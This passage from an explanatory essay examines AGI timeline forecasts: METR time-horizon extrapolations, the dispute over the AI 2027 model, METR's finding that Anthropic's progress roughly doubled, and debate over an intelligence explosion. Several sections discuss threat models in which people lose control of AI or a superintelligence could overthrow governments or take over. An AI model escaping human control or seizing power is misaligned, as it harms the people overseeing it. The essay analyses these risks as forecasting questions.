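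Greenblatt lowered his odds in a year when progress was faster than average, because he had thought it quite possible that 2025 would be faster still, with time horizons of eight hours by August. Progress that stays on trend changes little for a forecaster who expected the trend, but it makes very early AGI less likely, because most scenarios in which that happens require faster progress. Mowshowitz was right that GPT-5 didn't rule out AGI within years, and Greenblatt was right that it made AGI within three years less likely.

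Progress over the next year was faster than Greenblatt's revision had assumed. He had expected doublings of around 170 days, but METR's figures imply an average of nearly 130 days between March 2025 and November 2026. By April 2026 he had raised his estimate for the start of 2029 above its level before the cut.

### How much the superforecasters' miss proves

Mowshowitz thinks superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, reliably expect too little from AI. His favorite example is a 2022 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey covered the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, and three standard AI benchmarks. The figures are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened.

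| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the IMO | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

He attributes this to superforecasters' rule that nothing ever happens, which works well on most questions but fails on a technology that is improving exponentially. He admits that events with a 2% chance happen 2% of the time, but thinks 2.3% was too low to be a serious estimate.

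The IMO result alone is fairly weak evidence. The experts gave gold 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the result should raise a reader's trust in the experts relative to the superforecasters by that factor. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65, but the questions aren't independent, since faster progress in AI would raise all four scores. The four results are therefore real evidence of a bias, but a good deal weaker than 65 to 1.

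The experts were also far too pessimistic, so the survey is weak evidence that knowing more about AI corrects the error. Exam scores also don't show when AI will transform the economy. Dario Amodei knew a great deal about AI and still predicted too early a date for it to be writing nearly all code.

### From a time horizon to a date

Converting a time horizon into a date requires a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to the starting horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times as long. Reaching that target takes 2.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months, which gives a date of September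 2027.

| Doubling time | One month of work (167 hours) | One year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months, METR's latest | September 2027 | Around October 2028 |
| 170 days, Greenblatt's 2025 expectation | February 2028 | October 2029 |
| 210 days, the longer-run pace as of 2025 | May 2028 | June 2030 |

These dates are for a 50% success rate, and an employer would want a higher one. In early 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour at a 50% success rate but around 15 minutes at 80%. If that ratio still holds, reaching the same horizon at 80% takes two more doublings, which moves the first date in the table to April 2028.

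Even that would not be AGI. In 2025 Redwood Research estimated that it would take around two years to go from 80% reliability on month-long benchmark tasks to fully automated research engineering, and perhaps another 3 to 18 months before AI could do all of AI research. Greenblatt also expected horizons to lose much of their meaning beyond a month. The date produced by extrapolating the trend depends mostly on which target is chosen and whether the doubling time stays constant.

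### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 the writer titotal, a computational physicist, criticized the timeline model published with the scenario *AI 2027*. The model gave about 40% of its weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. The total is 4.5 divided by 0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting length.

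A Reddit user showed how odd this is by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That adds 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. The altered model still gave a median date of 2035 for a superhuman coder and a most likely date in 2026. The model hardly responded to evidence about what AI could already do, which is a problem even though a curve can be a fair approximation over a short period and behave absurdly outside it.

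titotal also pointed out that the model treated the 10% as certain, although it was among the most important numbers in the forecast. The arguments for a shrinking doubling time were thin. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them, but this makes progress between releases look faster than it really is. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to drop that argument and released an updated model that allowed for uncertainty about the 10%.

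In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi praised titotal for writing a detailed, high-effort critique and giving the forecasters a chance to respond. He objected to its framing because he thought careful readers got a thoughtful critique, while those who read only the beginning and the end got a dismissive mood. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reply, accepted many of the technical faults but found titotal much too confident about the philosophical conclusions.

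A commenter accused Mowshowitz of a double standard. Mowshowitz had objected to titotal's use of the word "bad" and apparent aim of lowering the status of *AI 2027*, but the commenter argued that *AI 2027* had itself used a gripping story and a media campaign to win attention. Another commenter, habryka, replied that dozens and perhaps hundreds of people had reviewed the scenario before publication, so it was much better vetted than titotal's post.

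That defense covers the scenario but not the timeline model. A member of the *AI 2027* team wrote in the same discussion that the team had put about 5% as much effort into the model as into the scenario, and that almost none of the scenario's reviewers had looked at the model. Nobody had raised titotal's objections before publication. The team had used the model partly to check dates it had reached by cruder means, so the model's faults weaken the support for those dates but don't show that the dates are wrong.

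## How fast he expects the transition to be

In 2023 Mowshowitz treated the speed of takeoff as an open question. *The Crux List*, published that year, consists almost entirely of questions on which he was very uncertain or other people strongly disagreed with him. He asked, but did not answer, how fast a takeoff to expect, what recursive self-improvement would require, and how the speed of takeoff would affect the race between developers and the time left for alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. He also left open whether speed was the right thing to ask about, since it might simply follow from the circumstances in which someone builds AGI.

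Some of his other questions also bear on speed. He asked how much developers could improve a model like GPT-4 without training a larger one, for example by adding tools and software around it. If this unused potential, which he called an overhang, is large, AI could suddenly become far more capable. He also asked whether a very intelligent AI could work out new technologies by calculation alone. If it needed many rounds of experiments, it could develop them only as fast as laboratories could run those experiments.

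A reader of the list suggested defining AGI as the point where the human part of the research is finished and the system needs only a working data center and time. Another reader replied with a hypothetical counterexample, a system that improves itself but takes five times as long to make each gain as it took to make the previous one. If it started ten gains below an average human and made the first in a week, it would need about 47,000 years to reach human level. So self-improvement doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff, because the speed depends on whether each improvement speeds up or slows down the next.

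### The process he describes

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a fast transition. AI agents improve steadily through 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 they start doing AI research, which speeds up further progress. Mowshowitz covered the scenario in detail that month and called it a serious attempt to write down what the future holds.

By November 2026 he was describing much the same process himself. A company builds an SAR and uses it to build better AIs. Those AIs are also better at AI research, so they build still better ones, and the company quickly ends up with a TED-AI or a superintelligence.

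The process has no exact starting point, but Mowshowitz considers it clearly underway when humans are increasingly out of the loop, progress is speeding up, and there is good reason to expect this to continue for at least what used to be many years' worth of progress. The last condition is a forecast, so people with the same data could disagree about whether the process has begun.

People might still be approving decisions after the Point of No Return, well before any visible takeover.

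### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

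Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

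The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can still compare models when the easier tests no longer distinguish them. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
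| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The bottom of the range, 1.1, would mean almost no acceleration. All these figures concern well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how they relate to broader real-world ability.

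METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Employees still direct the work, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

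METR also saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from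 METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

### From a twofold pace to a tenfold speedup of researchers

Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speedup to AI, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. A calculation from METR's figures gives about the same number. If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold speedup and separate causes multiply, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and other causes contribute the remaining 1.15. If the contributions add instead, AI's speedup is 1.8-fold.

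The result depends heavily on the starting figure. METR's low and high values of 1.3 and 3 give about 1.2 and 2.4 by the first method, and the estimate that includes all developers gives 1.3.

Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than it speeds up overall progress. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms, and only algorithmic progress has sped up. If each used to contribute half, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. If algorithms contributed two thirds, their progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

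Better algorithms in turn require both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model, Cobb-Douglas, in which the two matter equally. Algorithmic progress then grows with the square root of labor, so tripling progress takes nine times the labor, and doubling it takes four times. She raises her estimate to about ten times the labor because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster.

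Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, since ten people don't do ten times as much useful work per hour as one. Cotra compares the speedup to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

Anthropic's staff report a speedup of about 12 times, which fits her estimate surprisingly well. This is only modest support for the estimate, since people may overestimate how much AI helps them. Her estimate also depends heavily on METR's figure. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, and algorithms used to contribute half of that progress, the same model requires about 3.2 times the labor.

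### Why he changed his mind so little

Mowshowitz had already made the major changes to his view when METR published its speedup figure of 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models had put the speedup at about 1.7, so METR's figure was a small step up. Others had to revise their views more, because METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

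He thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models now rule out the view that progress jumped once, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate as before. He grants that the public models alone were consistent with this view, though he was always skeptical of it.

He also thinks METR is hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence, and he wants Congress to see the full report. METR's conclusion carries some extra weight because its team had not expected this result. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not be decisive.

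In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation, that Anthropic may have had the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, about a year later. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress didn't double in speed until late 2025, but the pattern was similar, with a sudden change of slope and roughly steady progress before and after. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup.

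If so, the twofold pace is little evidence of recursive self-improvement, because a company can adopt a new training method only once. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. But it attributes most of the present speedup to AI for reasons that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. Mowshowitz's comment that a twofold speedup mostly due to AI "seems like what has been obviously happening" is therefore too strong, because the speedup is fairly well supported but its cause is much less certain.

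### Whether acceleration becomes an explosion

Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or the results could matter less than people expect.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI's improvement of itself would keep speeding up even if the supply of computing power stayed fixed. He says this would require better AI to provide more research labor, that labor to increase the total research effort, and that effort to produce better AI.

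Whether the loop speeds up or slows down can depend on one of these links, as an invented example shows. Suppose that making AI 10% better adds 15% to research labor. Because experiments still have to wait for computing power, total research effort rises by only 7.5%, which makes AI 9% better. Each round then adds less than the one before. If the same extra labor had raised research effort by 10%, AI would have become 12% better, and each round would add more than the one before.

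Davidson now thinks that better AI provides much more research labor than he used to believe. Scores rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and he would have expected a rise that small to add far less labor. He also thinks that research effort is slightly more productive than he had assumed. People who doubt that AI supplied the extra labor should raise their estimate of how productive research effort is by more than he did, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster. nostalgebraist's explanation would fit a larger increase, since a new training method makes the same effort more productive.

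He changed his mind least about whether extra labor can make up for limited computing power. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that labor hardly helps by itself. But computing power might still limit progress to several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scale, so researchers couldn't find them without bigger training runs. Davidson concludes that an explosion may or may not happen, and he is less convinced of one than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

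This is the weakest part of Mowshowitz's mechanism, but his claim about the first step after an SAR could be true even without an explosion. Davidson expects automated research to make progress much faster even if the pace then stays constant. If a TED-AI is five years of ordinary progress beyond an SAR, research at a steady five times the ordinary pace would get there in one year. Getting from there to superintelligence quickly is more likely to require a pace that keeps rising.

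Some of Mowshowitz's readers raised a separate doubt in April 2025, asking how anyone would build enough power plants in time for the data centers in *AI 2027*. Others replied that new models replace old ones on the same machines, and that AI companies can outbid other customers for data centers. The skeptics answered that customers had already claimed most of the planned grid growth, and that permits take a long time. Slow construction is a serious problem for a forecast that depends on much more computing power, but it matters less to the process Davidson describes, which could in principle run on the chips a company already has.

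Ege Erdil's forecast is much slower than Mowshowitz's. Patel reports that Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the full automation Erdil expects around 2040 may include physical jobs that a superintelligence in a data center could not do at first. Still, Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, so he does not think limits on computing power or construction make one impossible.

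### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff in 2018, now thinks a very fast one could be close. He heads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

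He expects automated AI research to rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of research labor. At some point in that process, people would probably lose control of the systems they were producing. He put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He doubts that current risk assessment methods would reveal the problem in time.

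Slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion could be very dangerous, because someone might steal the AI or the methods for building it. Christiano therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms now, until they can protect both.

In his post *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz told readers that Christiano's argument mattered more than his own commentary. He wrote that, apart from the timing, the picture was remarkably close to the one Christiano might have drawn in 2016. Their estimates are compatible. Mowshowitz put the odds of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Superintelligence is a harder milestone, but Christiano's estimate of one in three is roughly consistent with those odds if the step from an SAR to superintelligence is short. Mowshowitz also considered a loss of control that year realistic but unlikely,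 which fits Christiano's estimate of a risk somewhat above 10%.

Christiano's short scenario is harder to reconcile with his 2018 prediction that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. Output is not yet growing nearly fast enough to double in four years. The prediction will fail if superintelligence arrives by late 2027 and transforms the economy immediately, but it could still come true if the economic effects take years to appear.

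Christiano also warns that there could be less time than in *AI 2027*, where a takeover comes about three years after the intelligence explosion. He thinks a system trained entirely inside a data center could already be so capable that people would have little chance of controlling it. If he is right, the time needed to build robots and factories would protect people less than the scenario's dates suggest.

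### Fast research and slow workplaces

Much of the resistance to these forecasts comes from people who use AI at work and see nothing like an explosion. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), one such reader asks Patel whether he has a real job in which he uses AI every day. Patel agrees with much of the complaint. He has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they learn poorly, and he thinks it is wrong to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work.

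He expects that to change after AI takes over AI research. Patel thinks this would pack so much progress into one year that AI would match the best human experts in every field soon afterward. If so, an ordinary office could look much the same until shortly before a very large change. What people see at work would be a poor guide to the speed of AI research, though it is still good evidence about diffusion. Patel and Christiano also discussed why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled. One possible reason is that revenue depends on what customers adopt, while METR's figure includes models that Anthropic had not yet released.

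The same distinction explains how Mowshowitz can expect very rapid progress once AI does AI research and still dismiss Jason Calacanis's prediction that Amazon will replace all its warehouse workers and drivers before 2030. Besides a capable AI model, Amazon would need robots and vehicles, and people or machines to install and maintain them across its network. By his reasoning, someone who gives superintelligence before 2030 a 50% chance should give Calacanis's prediction less than 50%, because even a superintelligence would need time to get all of that built.
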